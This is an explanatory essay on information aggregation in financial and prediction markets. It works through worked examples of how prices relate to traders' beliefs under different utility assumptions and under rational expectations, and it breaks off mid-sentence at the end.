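# Do asset prices aggregate dispersed beliefs when traders learn from the market?

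## What would it mean for a price to aggregate beliefs?

In economics, information aggregation is the process by which trading combines what many people separately know into a single price. Stock exchanges, betting exchanges and prediction markets (markets in contracts on events such as elections) bring together traders who disagree, and outsiders routinely use the prices as forecasts. The traders disagree partly because they have seen different evidence and partly because they start from different opinions. They also watch the price, and a trader who sees it rise may conclude that somebody else has good news and raise her estimate, so beliefs and prices affect each other. Since the 1970s, economists have studied whether this process leads to the probability that the traders' combined evidence would support.

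### Hayek's claim and Muth's term

The claim that prices pool knowledge comes from an argument about central planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that no planner has all the facts an economy depends on. Those facts are scattered among people like the shipper who makes a living from using spare space on ships, or the estate agent who hears of a passing opportunity. In his main example, either a new use for tin appears or a source of supply fails. The price rises and tin users economise, though hardly any of them know which happened. The market arrives at roughly the solution that "one single mind possessing all the information" might have reached, though Hayek added that the adjustments are probably never perfect.

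Tin users can respond well to a price without learning the probability of anything. People who use prices as forecasts want to read from them how likely an event is, and Hayek's example doesn't show that they can. Vives, in *Information and learning in markets*, contrasts Hayek's optimism with the view of John Maynard Keynes, who compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which entrants try to pick the faces that other entrants will pick. In such a market, the price may follow guesses about average opinion and have little connection to the underlying facts.

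In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) proposed that firms' expectations about future prices are essentially the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and he introduced the term "rational" for such expectations. He argued that if the theory predicted prices better than firms did, someone who knew the theory could profit by speculating in inventories or selling forecasts. Those opportunities disappear only when the firms' aggregate expectation matches the theory's prediction. Muth did not assume that firms predict perfectly or all agree. He argued that individual errors have a negligible effect on the aggregate as long as they are not strongly correlated.

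Later writers have used the term for two different ideas, which *Beliefs Aggregation and Return Predictability* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2016) calls weak and strong rational expectations. The weak version is the hypothesis that prices behave as if traders were rational, whatever the traders actually do. In the strong version, all traders start from the same probabilities, and each draws the correct inference from the price using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

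### A price that looks like a probability

The simplest security for studying these questions is the Arrow security, also called an Arrow-Debreu security, which pays one unit of money if a particular state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. Arrow (1964) used it in *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* to analyse how markets distribute risk. Suppose exactly one of two states, A and B, will occur, and the security for A costs 0.60. Someone who holds one of each security receives 1 whichever state occurs, so, ignoring interest, the pair must cost 1 and the security for B must cost 0.40. If the pair cost 0.97, anyone could buy it and make 0.03 without risk.

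Economists call the prices of Arrow securities state prices. They matter beyond betting because any ordinary asset is equivalent to a bundle of Arrow securities. A share that will be worth 30 in state A and 10 in state B has the same payoff as 30 securities for A and 10 for B, so at state prices of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, it costs 18 + 4 = 22.

Traders can also build claims on individual states from ordinary assets. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, give the example of a bond that pays 1 in both states and a risky asset that pays 1 only in the second state. A trader who buys the bond and sells the risky asset short holds a claim that pays only in the first state. With the bond at 1 and the risky asset at 0.40, that claim costs 0.60. A market is complete when traders can build a separate claim on every state that matters for payoffs. If there were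 a third state in which the risky asset also paid nothing, these two assets would no longer be enough, and neither price would reflect traders' disagreement about the relative likelihood of the first and third states.

Prediction markets sell Arrow securities directly. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, model the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange where each trader could invest at most $500. One contract in their model pays a dollar if, say, the Democratic candidate wins, and another pays a dollar if that candidate does not. Such prices can naturally be read as probabilities, and *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, a 2012 paper on markets in many linked events, reads them that way without further comment. If an asset that pays $1 when an event occurs sells for $0.75, the paper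 takes the market probability of the event to be 75%.

There are decent reasons to read the price of 0.60 as the probability of A, but they don't show that it is one in any sense an outsider should care about. State prices lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, as probabilities do. Also, a trader who cares only about her average gain, and who gives A a probability of π, expects to make π − 0.60 on each security she buys at 0.60. She buys if π is above 0.60 and sells if it is below, so the price separates the optimists from the pessimists.

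Risk complicates the link between prices and beliefs. Lecture notes from Queen's University derive the state price as the product of a discount factor, the probability of the state, and the value of an extra unit of consumption in that state relative to its value today. Suppose everybody agrees that A and B are equally likely, but each person will have 2 units to consume in A and 3 in B. With log utility, an extra unit is worth 1/2 in A and 1/3 in B, so the state prices stand in the ratio 3 to 2. The security for A costs 0.60, although nobody thinks A is more likely than B, because people pay extra for money that arrives in bad times. This effect matters a great deal for shares but much less for bets on an event that leaves the traders' total wealth unchanged, a condition that Ottaviani and Sørensen treat as a defining feature of prediction markets. The examples from here on assume that total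 wealth is the same in both states, which leaves only the link between price and beliefs to explain.

### Evidence and priors

A trader's probability for A depends on her prior, which is the probability she holds before receiving any private information, and on her private signal, which is evidence that only she sees. Signals are correlated with the outcome, but Ottaviani and Sørensen model priors as personal opinions that carry no information about it. So a trader who learns of a colleague's evidence should revise her estimate, but she has no reason to if she learns only that the colleague started out more optimistic.

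Suppose Ann and Ben both assign A a probability of 0.60. If each began at 1/2 and then saw an independent signal for A that is right 60% of the time, their combined evidence supports a probability of about 0.69. If both instead began at 0.60 and have seen no signals, they have no evidence to combine, and the probability stays at 0.60. Someone who knows only their current probabilities cannot tell which case holds.

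The difference is clearer when Ann and Ben disagree. Suppose Ann's probability is 0.60 and Ben's is 0.40. If opposite signals moved them there from a shared prior of 1/2, the signals cancel, and both would accept 0.50 after comparing notes. If they disagree because their priors differ, comparing notes changes nothing, and a price of 0.50 would be a compromise between two opinions rather than an estimate based on their joint evidence. So only differences in information can be aggregated in the strict sense. Robert Aumann, whom Ottaviani and Sørensen quote, remarked in 1976 that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are implicitly exchanging information, but not when the differences in their priors are "innate".

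Much of the theory therefore assumes a common prior, meaning that all traders would agree if they had the same information. Morris (2008, first published in 1995) questions this in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asking why economists let people have personal utilities but are reluctant to let them have personal probabilities. Ottaviani and Sørensen find the assumption sensible for events that people have experienced many times, but much less so for a particular election. Priors can also differ about how precise each trader's signal is. In the model of Kyle and colleagues, each trader thinks his own signal is more precise than the others think it is, and everybody knows this.

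### Three standards for a price

*Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, a 2014 paper on prediction market design, observes that earlier work focused on the mechanism (incentives, liquidity, the market maker's possible losses) and neglected what the prices mean. People who call a price accurate may be using any of three standards.

The price might equal some average of the traders' beliefs, as it does in several models. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022), for example, derives a final price equal to the geometric mean of the beliefs when traders have exponential utility. An average is a fair description of opinion, but it does not in general capture what the separate pieces of evidence jointly imply, as Ann and Ben's two signals for A show.

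Under the strict and much stronger definition, a price aggregates beliefs if it equals the pooled posterior, the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from the common prior and all the private signals together. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, makes this easy to check by giving three traders signals that together determine whether a security pays 0 or 1, so the pooled posterior is also 0 or 1. Outside the laboratory, the combined signals usually leave some doubt about the payoff.

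Forecasters tend to care about the true frequency of A across many cases in which traders have the same evidence. The pooled posterior matches this frequency only if the shared prior and the shared view of the signals' reliability are right.

In each of the following cases two traders hold beliefs that average 0.60.

| Where the beliefs come from | Average belief | Pooled posterior | How often A occurs |
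|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1/2; each saw a separate signal for A, right 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.69 | 69% |
| Prior 1/2; both saw the same signal for A, right 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Prior 1/2; each saw a separate signal for A that both trust at 60% but that is worthless | 0.60 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Priors of 0.80 and 0.40, no signals | 0.60 | None | Beliefs do not settle it |

A price of 0.60 meets all three standards if the traders saw the same signal. If they saw separate, reliable signals, it is a correct average but a poor forecast. If the signals were worthless, a price of 0.69 would aggregate the traders' information exactly as their shared beliefs require, but it would be further from the truth than the plain average.

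Share markets can go wrong in the same way. Kyle and colleagues consider investors who all use the same wrong growth rate for a company's dividends. If investors require a return of 6% a year and expect growth of 2% when the correct figure is 3%, the paper's formula gives an average return of 7%. The price reflects the investors' belief perfectly, but an outsider who knew the correct growth rate could predict that the share will do better than they expect.

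Some uses of a price don't require an accurate probability. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) distinguishes markets whose price converges to the correct probability from markets whose price only ends up on the right side of 1/2 and so picks the winner. Similarly, *Condorcet Markets* (2023) evaluates prices by how good a yes-or-no decision they would support. A price of 0.55 for a candidate whose true chance is 0.90 passes this kind of test, though it would badly mislead anyone deciding how much to bet.

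### Ten traders and two states

A slightly larger example lets us compare different accounts of how prices form. There are again two states, A and B, and ten traders share a prior of 1/2 on each. Each trader receives one private signal for either A or B, which is correct with probability 0.6. The signals are independent given the state. Seven traders receive a signal for A and three receive a signal for B.

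The calculation is easiest in odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 1/2 corresponds to odds of 1. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is true. A signal for A has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a signal for B has the inverse, 1/1.5. A trader who starts at odds of 1 therefore moves to odds of 1.5 (a probability of 0.60) after a signal for A, or to odds of 1/1.5 (a probability of 0.40) after a signal for B.

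Somebody who saw all ten signals would multiply all ten ratios. Three of the signals for A cancel against the three for B, which leaves

1.5⁷ / 1.5³ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06,

and odds of 5.06 correspond to a probability of 5.06/6.06, or about 0.835. This is the pooled posterior.

On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition. The log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), start at 0. Each signal for A adds about 0.405 and each signal for B subtracts the same amount, so seven signals for A and three for B give a total of four times 0.405, or about 1.62. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so a hundred traders who split 52 to 48 would give the same probability, 0.835, as ten who split seven to three.

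The addition is valid only for independent evidence. If two of the seven traders had read the same report, that report should count once, and the pooled posterior would drop to about 0.77.

Counting cases confirms the figure. If the situation were repeated 10,000 times with A true and 10,000 times with B true, traders would receive seven signals for A and three for B about 2,150 times in the first set and about 425 times in the second. A is therefore true in about 2,150 of the 2,575 cases with this evidence, or 83.5%. The pooled posterior matches the true frequency here because the example assumes that traders are right about the prior and the quality of their signals.

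The plain average of the ten beliefs, seven at 0.60 and three at 0.40, is 0.54, far below the 0.835 probability given all ten signals. State A is more likely on either figure, but somebody offered the security for A at 0.70 should refuse it if the probability is 0.54 and buy it if the probability is 0.835. None of the traders has seen the seven-to-three split. Each knows one signal and can watch the price.

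## What does the price say when traders do not learn from it?

In the simplest case, the ten traders don't treat the price as evidence. Each keeps the belief that her own signal supports, 0.60 or 0.40, and bets as much as she is willing to risk. The market clears at the price where the amount traders want to buy equals the amount they want to sell. Pennock and Wellman analyse this case in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013, first published in 1997), assuming that traders dislike risk, take the price as given and value money equally in both states.

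If risk-averse traders do not learn from the price, it must lie between their lowest and highest beliefs, whatever their exact preferences. Each trader buys the security for A if her belief is above the price and sells it if her belief is below. If the price were above every belief, all of them would want to sell, and if it were below every belief, all would want to buy, so the market could not clear. In the example, the price must be between 0.40 and 0.60, so it cannot equal the pooled posterior of 0.835.

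### Log utility and the arithmetic average

Where the price falls within that range depends on how much each trader bets. Suppose a trader has wealth w, gives A a probability of π, and buys x securities at price p (a negative x means that she sells). She will have w + x(1 − p) if A occurs and w − xp if B occurs. With log utility, she chooses x to maximise

π ln(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − π) ln(w − xp).

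At the best x, a slightly larger bet would add as much expected utility through state A as it would cost through state B:

π(1 − p) / (w + x(1 − p)) = (1 − π)p / (w − xp).

Solving this first-order condition for x gives

x = w(π − p) / (p(1 − p)).

Her bet is proportional to her wealth and to the gap between her belief and the price. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock point out in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that the Kelly rule, a gambling formula that maximises the long-run growth of wealth, gives the same bet.

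For the market to clear, the bets must sum to zero. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for everyone and drops out, leaving Σ wᵢ(πᵢ − p) = 0, or

p = Σ wᵢπᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Mark Rubinstein obtained this result in the 1970s, and Beygelzimer and colleagues present the argument above as a simplified version of his.

If the ten traders are equally rich, the price is 0.54. If each has 100 units of wealth, the seven optimists buy about 24 securities each and the three pessimists sell about 56 each, for a total of about 169 on each side. Each pessimist trades more than each optimist because the pessimists' belief is 0.14 away from the price and the optimists' is only 0.06 away.

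Wealth can affect the price as much as evidence does. If each of the three pessimists were five times as rich as each optimist, the price would drop to 0.46, on the wrong side of 1/2, even though the signals are the same. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) counts this as a market failure because a few very rich traders can pull the price far from the plain average. Betting also changes who is rich, as a later section discusses. People who don't trade have no weight in the price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* finds that political traders differ greatly from voters in general on every characteristic it could observe.

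### Exponential utility and the geometric average

Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the size of a bet doesn't depend on wealth. Utility is −e^(−cy), where y is the trader's gain and c measures her risk aversion. Economists call 1/c her risk tolerance. The first-order condition becomes

π(1 − p) e^(−c(1 − p)x) = (1 − π)p e^(cpx).

Write L(π) for the log odds of π. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

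x = (L(π) − L(p)) / c.

The bet now depends on the gap in log odds. Setting the sum of the bets to zero, with tᵢ = 1/cᵢ for each trader's risk tolerance, gives

L(p) = Σ tᵢL(πᵢ) / Σ tᵢ.

The log odds of the price are the average of the traders' log odds, weighted by risk tolerance. Equivalently, the price is a normalised geometric average of their probabilities. The price of A is the weighted geometric mean of the traders' probabilities for A, divided by the sum of that mean and the corresponding mean for B, so that the prices of A and B add up to 1.

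The result goes back to Robert Wilson's 1968 theory of syndicates, which are groups that make a risky decision together and share the payoff. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected his main theorem, showing that linear sharing contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate to exist when beliefs differ. The pricing formula follows from the two steps above and doesn't depend on that theorem.

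Statisticians already used the same formula, called the logarithmic opinion pool, to combine experts' forecasts. They had trouble justifying the weights, which were supposed to reflect expertise but were usually ad hoc. Pennock and Wellman's derivation gives the weights a definite meaning, since a trader's weight increases with her willingness to take risks. A forecaster might not want to weight beliefs this way, because nothing in the model makes more risk-tolerant traders better informed.

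With equal risk tolerance, the ten traders' average log odds are 4 × 0.405 / 10, or about 0.162, which gives a price of 0.5405. This is almost the same as the price under log utility, because all ten beliefs are close to 1/2. The two formulas can differ a lot when a trader is nearly certain. For two equally weighted traders with beliefs of 0.50 and 0.99, the arithmetic average is 0.745 and the geometric one is about 0.91.

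### Why the price falls short of the pooled evidence

The CARA formula shows exactly what goes wrong. With a prior of 1/2, pooling the evidence means adding up the ten traders' log odds, which gives 1.62, but the market averages them, which gives 0.162. More generally, if n traders share a prior, have equal risk tolerance and see independent signals, then

log odds of the price = log odds of the prior + (sum of the signals' log likelihood ratios) / n.

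Every trader's belief includes the shared prior, so averaging the beliefs counts the prior once, as it should. But each signal affects only one trader's belief, so averaging gives it 1/n of its proper weight. Adding more traders of the same kind would not correct this.

Traders' tolerance for risk does add up. Pennock and Wellman prove that the group's total demand equals that of a single trader whose belief equals the equilibrium price and whose risk tolerance is the sum of everyone's. They describe the group as acting, in some sense, with more confidence than any member. In the example, this confidence affects only the size of the bets. The ten traders together bet like one person who is ten times as tolerant of risk as each of them and thinks A has a 54% chance.

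An outsider can still recover the traders' combined information from the price if they know how the traders formed their beliefs. Suppose the outsider knows that ten equally risk-tolerant traders started from a prior of 1/2 and saw independent signals. Raising the odds implied by the price, 1.176, to the tenth power then gives 5.06, the odds of the pooled posterior. If the traders had instead all read the same report, the price would already be correct, and this adjustment would badly overstate the evidence.

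Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, suggest treating each trader's belief as a noisy signal of the true likelihood, which would justify averaging. If the noise is normally distributed, the mean belief is an efficient estimate because the errors tend to cancel. This could describe people who all study the same polls and make independent mistakes. It doesn't describe the ten traders, because each belief of 0.60 or 0.40 is the correct response to a single signal, not a mistaken estimate of what all ten signals imply.

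### When wealth is scarcer in one state

If total wealth differs between states, state prices depend on scarcity as well as beliefs. Zimper (2022), in *Belief aggregation for representative agent models*, gives a general formula for separating the two effects in a complete market where traders share a utility function u but differ in beliefs and endowments.

His starting point is again the first-order condition. Let cᵢ(s) be what trader i will have in state s after trading, u′ the value of an extra unit, and p(s) the state price. At her best portfolio,

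u′(cᵢ(s)) πᵢ(s) = λᵢ p(s),

where λᵢ is the value to her of an extra unit to invest. This holds for every trader, so any weighted sum of the left-hand sides is proportional to the state price too. Dividing by the value of an extra unit at the economy's total wealth e(s) removes the effect of scarcity and leaves a belief:

P(s) ∝ [1 / u′(e(s))] × Σ αᵢ u′(cᵢ(s)) πᵢ(s).

The weights αᵢ can be any positive numbers, and the results are scaled to sum to 1. P is the belief that would lead a single "representative" trader who owned everything to choose not to trade at the market's prices. With log utility, the formula becomes Rubinstein's wealth-weighted average. With CARA utility, it becomes the geometric average, provided the representative trader owns the average endowment instead of the total.

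The correction can be large. Suppose that the ten traders have log utility and, as in the earlier example, will each own 2 units in state A and 3 in state B. Their average belief implies odds of 1.17 for A. Scarcity multiplies these odds by 1.5, so the security for A costs about 0.64. The price could not exceed every trader's belief before, but now it does, because optimists and pessimists alike value the security as insurance. The price is also closer to 0.835, but only by luck, since it would be about 0.44 if the traders owned 3 units in A and 2 in B.

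To undo the correction, an outsider needs to know the utility function and the total wealth in each state. The market must also be complete. Zimper notes that with only two assets and three or more states, many aggregate beliefs fit the same prices.

A representative trader can match the prices without matching everything else about the market. In *Aggregation of Heterogenous Beliefs and Asset Pricing in Complete Financial Markets*, Calvet, Grandmont and Lemaire also require that replacing each investor's belief with the shared one not change how much she values an extra unit of any asset. Log utility satisfies this automatically. For other utility functions, they may have to scale the economy's total wealth up or down, which they attribute to an "aggregation bias".

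Norman (2026), in *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, uses an example with two consumers to illustrate the problem. Each consumer's utility is the square root of consumption. The first owns one unit of consumption in state L and assigns state H a probability of 1/2. The second owns one unit in H and assigns H a probability of 3/4. The equilibrium prices imply a probability of 0.659 for H. But if both consumers held that belief, they would have to consume 0.307 and 0.635 units, respectively, to value the assets as they originally did. Those amounts total 0.942, which is less than the one unit in the economy.

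Calvet and colleagues would shrink the economy to fit the representative agent, whereas Norman keeps its size unchanged and makes the agent averse to ambiguity, meaning reluctant to rely on any single probability. In the example, this agent considers every probability for H from about 0.649 to 0.679 and judges each plan by the probability that is worst for that plan. Norman proves that when total wealth is the same in every state, exactly one such representation departs as little as possible from an ordinary single belief. He extends the result to unequal wealth by adding an earlier stage of productive investment.

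So an economist who models the market as one investor may find that investor unsure of the odds, even though every actual trader has a definite belief. This way of interpreting disagreement does not make the price more accurate, and the implied probability of H is still 0.659.

### Manski's objection

The averages above depend on risk aversion, which makes traders bet more the further their beliefs are from the price. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, instead assumes that traders care only about their expected gain and have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs. A trader whose belief is just above the price therefore spends her whole budget on A, as does a trader who is certain of A.

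Let F be the share of the money spent on A. The exchange issues the securities for A and B in pairs, so there are equal numbers of each. A security for A costs p and one for B costs 1 − p, so F/p = (1 − F)/(1 − p), and therefore F = p. At a price of 0.33, for example, a third of the money must belong to people with beliefs above 0.33 and two-thirds to people with beliefs below it. An outsider can infer from the price how much of the money is on each side, but not how far the traders' beliefs are from the price.

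This puts only loose limits on the average belief. The average is highest if everyone above the price is certain of A and everyone else is just below the price:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × p = 2p − p².

It is lowest if everyone below the price is certain of B and everyone else is just above the price:

p × p + (1 − p) × 0 = p².

A price of 0.40 is therefore compatible with any average belief between 0.16 and 0.64, and a price of 0.50 with any between 0.25 and 0.75. Prices near 0 or 1 narrow the range more. At a price of 0.95, the average belief must be between about 0.90 and 1.

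Under Manski's assumptions, the price for the ten traders is 0.60. At any price between 0.40 and 0.60, the optimists would put 70% of the money on A, which is too much for the market to clear. At 0.60 they are indifferent between A and B, so some of their money can go to B. The price would also be 0.60 if six, eight or all ten traders had received a signal for A, although the pooled posterior ranges from 0.69 with six such signals to 0.98 with ten. An outsider with enough background knowledge could therefore work out the signals from the price under CARA, but not under Manski's assumptions.

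Manski's result shows that risk neutrality alone is not enough to make a price equal a probability. When traders still disagree at the market price and have limited budgets, risk neutrality makes the price a worse estimate of their average belief. Risk neutrality often appears on lists of conditions for a price to equal a probability. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of prediction markets in economic statistics, includes it along with common priors, competitive trading, no fees and enough liquidity.

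### How close is the price to the average belief?

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that Manski had picked the worst case. They assumed that traders take the price as given, that wealth is unrelated to beliefs, and that nobody uses the security as insurance. Under these assumptions, the price equals the mean belief if traders have log utility. For other degrees of risk aversion, they calculated prices numerically. With beliefs spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean. The gap widened when they doubled the spread, and it was largest for prices near 0 or 1.

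Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, worked out which way the price departs from the mean belief. All his traders have the same constant relative risk aversion, where a coefficient of 0 means risk neutrality and 1 means log utility. Wealth is again unrelated to beliefs. If beliefs are spread symmetrically around their mean, the price is further from 1/2 than the mean when the coefficient is above 1, and generally closer to 1/2 when it is below 1. He proved the second result for most coefficients below 1 and relied on numerical analysis for those between 0 and 1/2. The price was within 0.008 of the mean for several single-peaked belief distributions and coefficients of 0.68 to 0.97, the range estimated in an earlier study.

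Much depends on the assumption that the distribution of traders' beliefs has a single peak. In Manski's extreme cases, traders cluster at two beliefs, one of them complete certainty. Gjerstad considers this implausible for something like a presidential election, but it is less obviously implausible for questions that split traders into two camps.

The evidence on actual beliefs is indirect but mostly favours the replies. Just before the 2004 US presidential election, a security on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, and about 62% of people in polls thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz looked for distributions of beliefs that fit both numbers, and the implied mean belief ranged from 0.54 to 0.59 across all their assumptions, including Manski's. But they had to assume that traders' beliefs resembled the public's, and most of the models put the mean belief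 close to the price anyway when the price is near 1/2.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared betting prices with 1.4 million probabilities that contest entrants had assigned to American football results. Prices were close to the average belief but tended to be further from 1/2, which fits a risk aversion coefficient of about 5. A similar comparison of stock option prices with a consumer survey fitted a coefficient of 1 or 2. Neither comparison includes data on the beliefs of the people who set the prices, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz don't regard the exercise as a robust way to measure risk aversion.

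In a postscript, Manski accepted the log-utility result but held that the price generally depends on the joint distribution of beliefs, budgets and risk preferences. Another reply, the Marginal Revolution blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), called his paper something of a red herring. It argued that supporters of prediction markets claim that prices predict well, not that they equal the mean belief, and that Manski had not offered a better way to combine people's information.

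The blog post is right that the mean belief is the wrong target. In the other replies, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, and separately Gjerstad, give good reasons to expect a price near the mean when beliefs are not too spread out, but such a price can still be a poor forecast. For the ten traders it would be near 0.54, and someone who knew how their beliefs had formed could make a much better forecast.

The average can still be a better forecast than almost any individual's. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite ProbabilitySports, an online contest in which the unweighted average of the entries outperformed 99.7% of participants. A sensible trader might therefore move her belief partway towards the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that gamblers who bet only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, a common precaution, behave exactly as if they had moved their beliefs this way and then bet the full Kelly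 amount.

But this kind of deference doesn't improve the price. If all ten traders move halfway towards 0.54, their beliefs become 0.57 and 0.47, and the average is still 0.54, so they trade less at the same price. Manski proves that his risk-neutral traders' revisions also leave the price unchanged, as long as nobody's belief crosses it. A trader who could work out from 0.54 that seven of the ten signals favoured A would revise her belief much more. She would want to buy at that price even if her own signal had favoured B, and if all ten traders reasoned this way, nobody would sell.

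## Can one price reveal what all traders know?

If the ten traders learn from the price, it can't stay at 0.54, and they will learn from any new price too. Economists handle this circularity by looking for a rule linking signals to prices that remains correct when everyone knows it and acts on it. The result is called a rational expectations equilibrium.

### The definition, step by step

Zame (2006), in *Information and Markets*, gives a standard definition, which comes down to four steps:

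1. A price map assigns a price to every combination of signals that the traders might receive.
2. Each trader sees the price and her own signal. She rules out every combination for which the map gives a different price, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.
3. She chooses the bet that is best for her given the resulting belief.
4. For every combination of signals, the traders' demands match the supply at the price that the map assigns.

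The fourth step is the most demanding because the map that traders assumed in the first step must now clear the market. Dutta and Morris (1997) point out in *The Revelation of Information and Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* that the definition assumes all traders agree on the map and each is certain of it. Without that certainty, there can be equilibria in which the price reveals only part of the information.

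Suppose the ten traders have log utility and equal wealth. If they ignore the price, each additional signal for A raises the price by 0.02, as the second column shows.

| Signals for A, out of ten | Price without learning | Pooled posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.692 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.835 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.919 |

The map in the second column fails the fourth step if traders believe in it, because at 0.54 they all infer seven signals for A and want to buy. The map in the third column passes. At 0.835 every trader again infers seven signals for A, but now her belief equals the price. A risk-averse trader doesn't bet at odds she considers fair, so demand is zero, which matches the supply of bets. The same holds for every other count.

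No other map from counts to prices works. If each count had its own price, everybody could infer the count from the price, which would then have to equal their shared belief. Suppose instead that six and seven signals for A led to the same price. A trader with a signal for A would consider seven somewhat more likely than a trader with a signal for B would, so their probabilities for A would be about 0.757 and 0.742. The first would buy and the second would sell, but a price that balances six buyers against four sellers can't also balance seven against three. The same argument rules out any other grouping of counts, so the only consistent price with seven signals for A is 0.835.

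### What traders need to know

To work out the count from the price of 0.54, a trader needs three facts about the market.

The first is the accuracy of the signals. If they were right 70% of the time, 0.54 would mean six signals for A, not seven. Inferring seven happens to be harmless here, since six such signals out of ten support a probability of 0.845.

A mistake about the number of traders leads to a larger error. With twenty equally rich traders, a price of 0.54 would mean fourteen signals for A and a pooled posterior of 0.96.

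A mistake about the weights is the worst kind. In the earlier example with three rich pessimists, the price without learning is about 0.46. Someone who assumed equal wealth would infer three signals for A and conclude that A's probability is 0.165, when it is 0.835.

At the equilibrium price, a trader can skip this arithmetic and use the price as her probability. But she has to be sure that the price is the equilibrium one, and it reached equilibrium because the other traders knew the map.

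Shares are harder to read than bets because their price includes a discount for risk. QuantEcon's *Rational Learning and Rational Expectations* works through a market in which each trader owns one share and the return equals a signal plus unpredictable noise. If everybody knows the signal s, the price is

p = s − Nσ² / Σθₙ,

where N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of the noise and θₙ is each trader's risk tolerance. With two traders, a variance of 1 and tolerances of 1 and 2, a signal of 1 leads to a price of 0.33. An observer who thought the tolerances added up to 4 would infer a signal of 0.83. She would have mistaken some of the good news for a lower discount.

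In *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning*, Blume and Easley (1993) consider it an open question how traders could come to have the right model of prices. A later section takes up this question.

### Grossman's average signal

Sanford Grossman showed in 1976 that a share price can also combine signals completely. Liu (2024), in *Grossman (1976) Notes*, sets out the derivation. Each of n traders has CARA utility and sees the share's future payoff plus a private error. The payoff has mean μ and variance σ², and the errors are independent with variance σₑ². Ignoring interest, the equilibrium price is

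p = (1 − ρ²)μ + ρ²Ȳ − risk discount, with ρ² = σ² / (σ² + σₑ²/n),

where Ȳ is the average of the signals. The discount depends on the supply of shares and the traders' total risk tolerance. Anyone who knows those can recover Ȳ from the price.

Suppose that μ is 100, σ² is 4, σₑ² is 36, and nine traders receive signals that average 104. A single signal should get a weight of 4/40, so traders who ignored the price would on average expect a payoff of 100.4. Averaging the nine signals reduces the noise variance to 4, so the average should get a weight of 4/8, and in equilibrium every trader expects 102. The price without learning is too low here for the same reason as in the betting market.

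The average of the traders' signals is a sufficient statistic, meaning that anyone who knows it learns nothing more about the payoff from the individual signals. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Grossman describing a price that "summarizes all the information in the market". As a result, a trader's demand no longer depends on her own signal.

### How general is full revelation?

Grossman's result relies on a particular utility function and normal distributions. Roy Radner proved a much more general result in 1979. If there are finitely many possible signals, a fully revealing equilibrium exists generically, which means exceptions disappear after almost any small change in the traders' wealth, tastes or beliefs.

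The proof starts with a hypothetical market in which all the signals are announced and each combination of signals has a market-clearing price. If these prices are all different, they are also a rational expectations equilibrium of the real market, because traders can infer the combination from the price without the announcement. Two combinations might have the same price by coincidence, but this is rare when the number of combinations is finite, and a slight change to the economy normally removes the coincidence. In the ten-trader market, 1,024 combinations of signals produce only eleven prices, but this doesn't matter because combinations with the same count have the same implications for A.

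Radner's theorem requires only that the prices differ, however slightly. Traders might have to distinguish 0.8350 from 0.8351, which is hard when prices move in whole cents.

If signals can vary continuously, the number of prices matters. Allen (1981), in *Generic Existence of Completely Revealing Equilibria for Economies with Uncertainty*, found conditions under which revealing equilibria exist for most economies. Jordan, in *The generic existence of rational expectations equilibrium in the higher dimensional case*, describes how existence depends on the dimensions of private information and prices, roughly how many independent numbers are needed to describe each. If information has fewer dimensions than prices, fully revealing equilibria exist generically. If it has the same number, whole regions of economies have no equilibrium. If it has more, Jordan showed that a large class of economies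 has equilibria arbitrarily close to full revelation.

### Why Arrow securities help

A pooled posterior over S states has S − 1 free numbers, since the probabilities must sum to 1. A complete set of Arrow securities has S − 1 free relative prices for the same reason. When total wealth is equal in every state, the prices can therefore match the pooled posterior exactly.

With fewer securities, very different information can lead to the same price. Suppose traders are indifferent to risk and a share will be worth 30 in state A, 20 in B and 10 in C. The share costs 20 if the traders' combined evidence proves that B will occur. It also costs 20 if the evidence rules out B and leaves A and C equally likely. The Arrow securities for A, B and C would cost 0, 1 and 0 in the first case and 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the second.

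If wealth is scarcer in one state, the level of a state price isn't a probability, but its change can still be informative. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, consider traders who trade once before they receive any signals and again afterwards. They prove that there is an equilibrium in which

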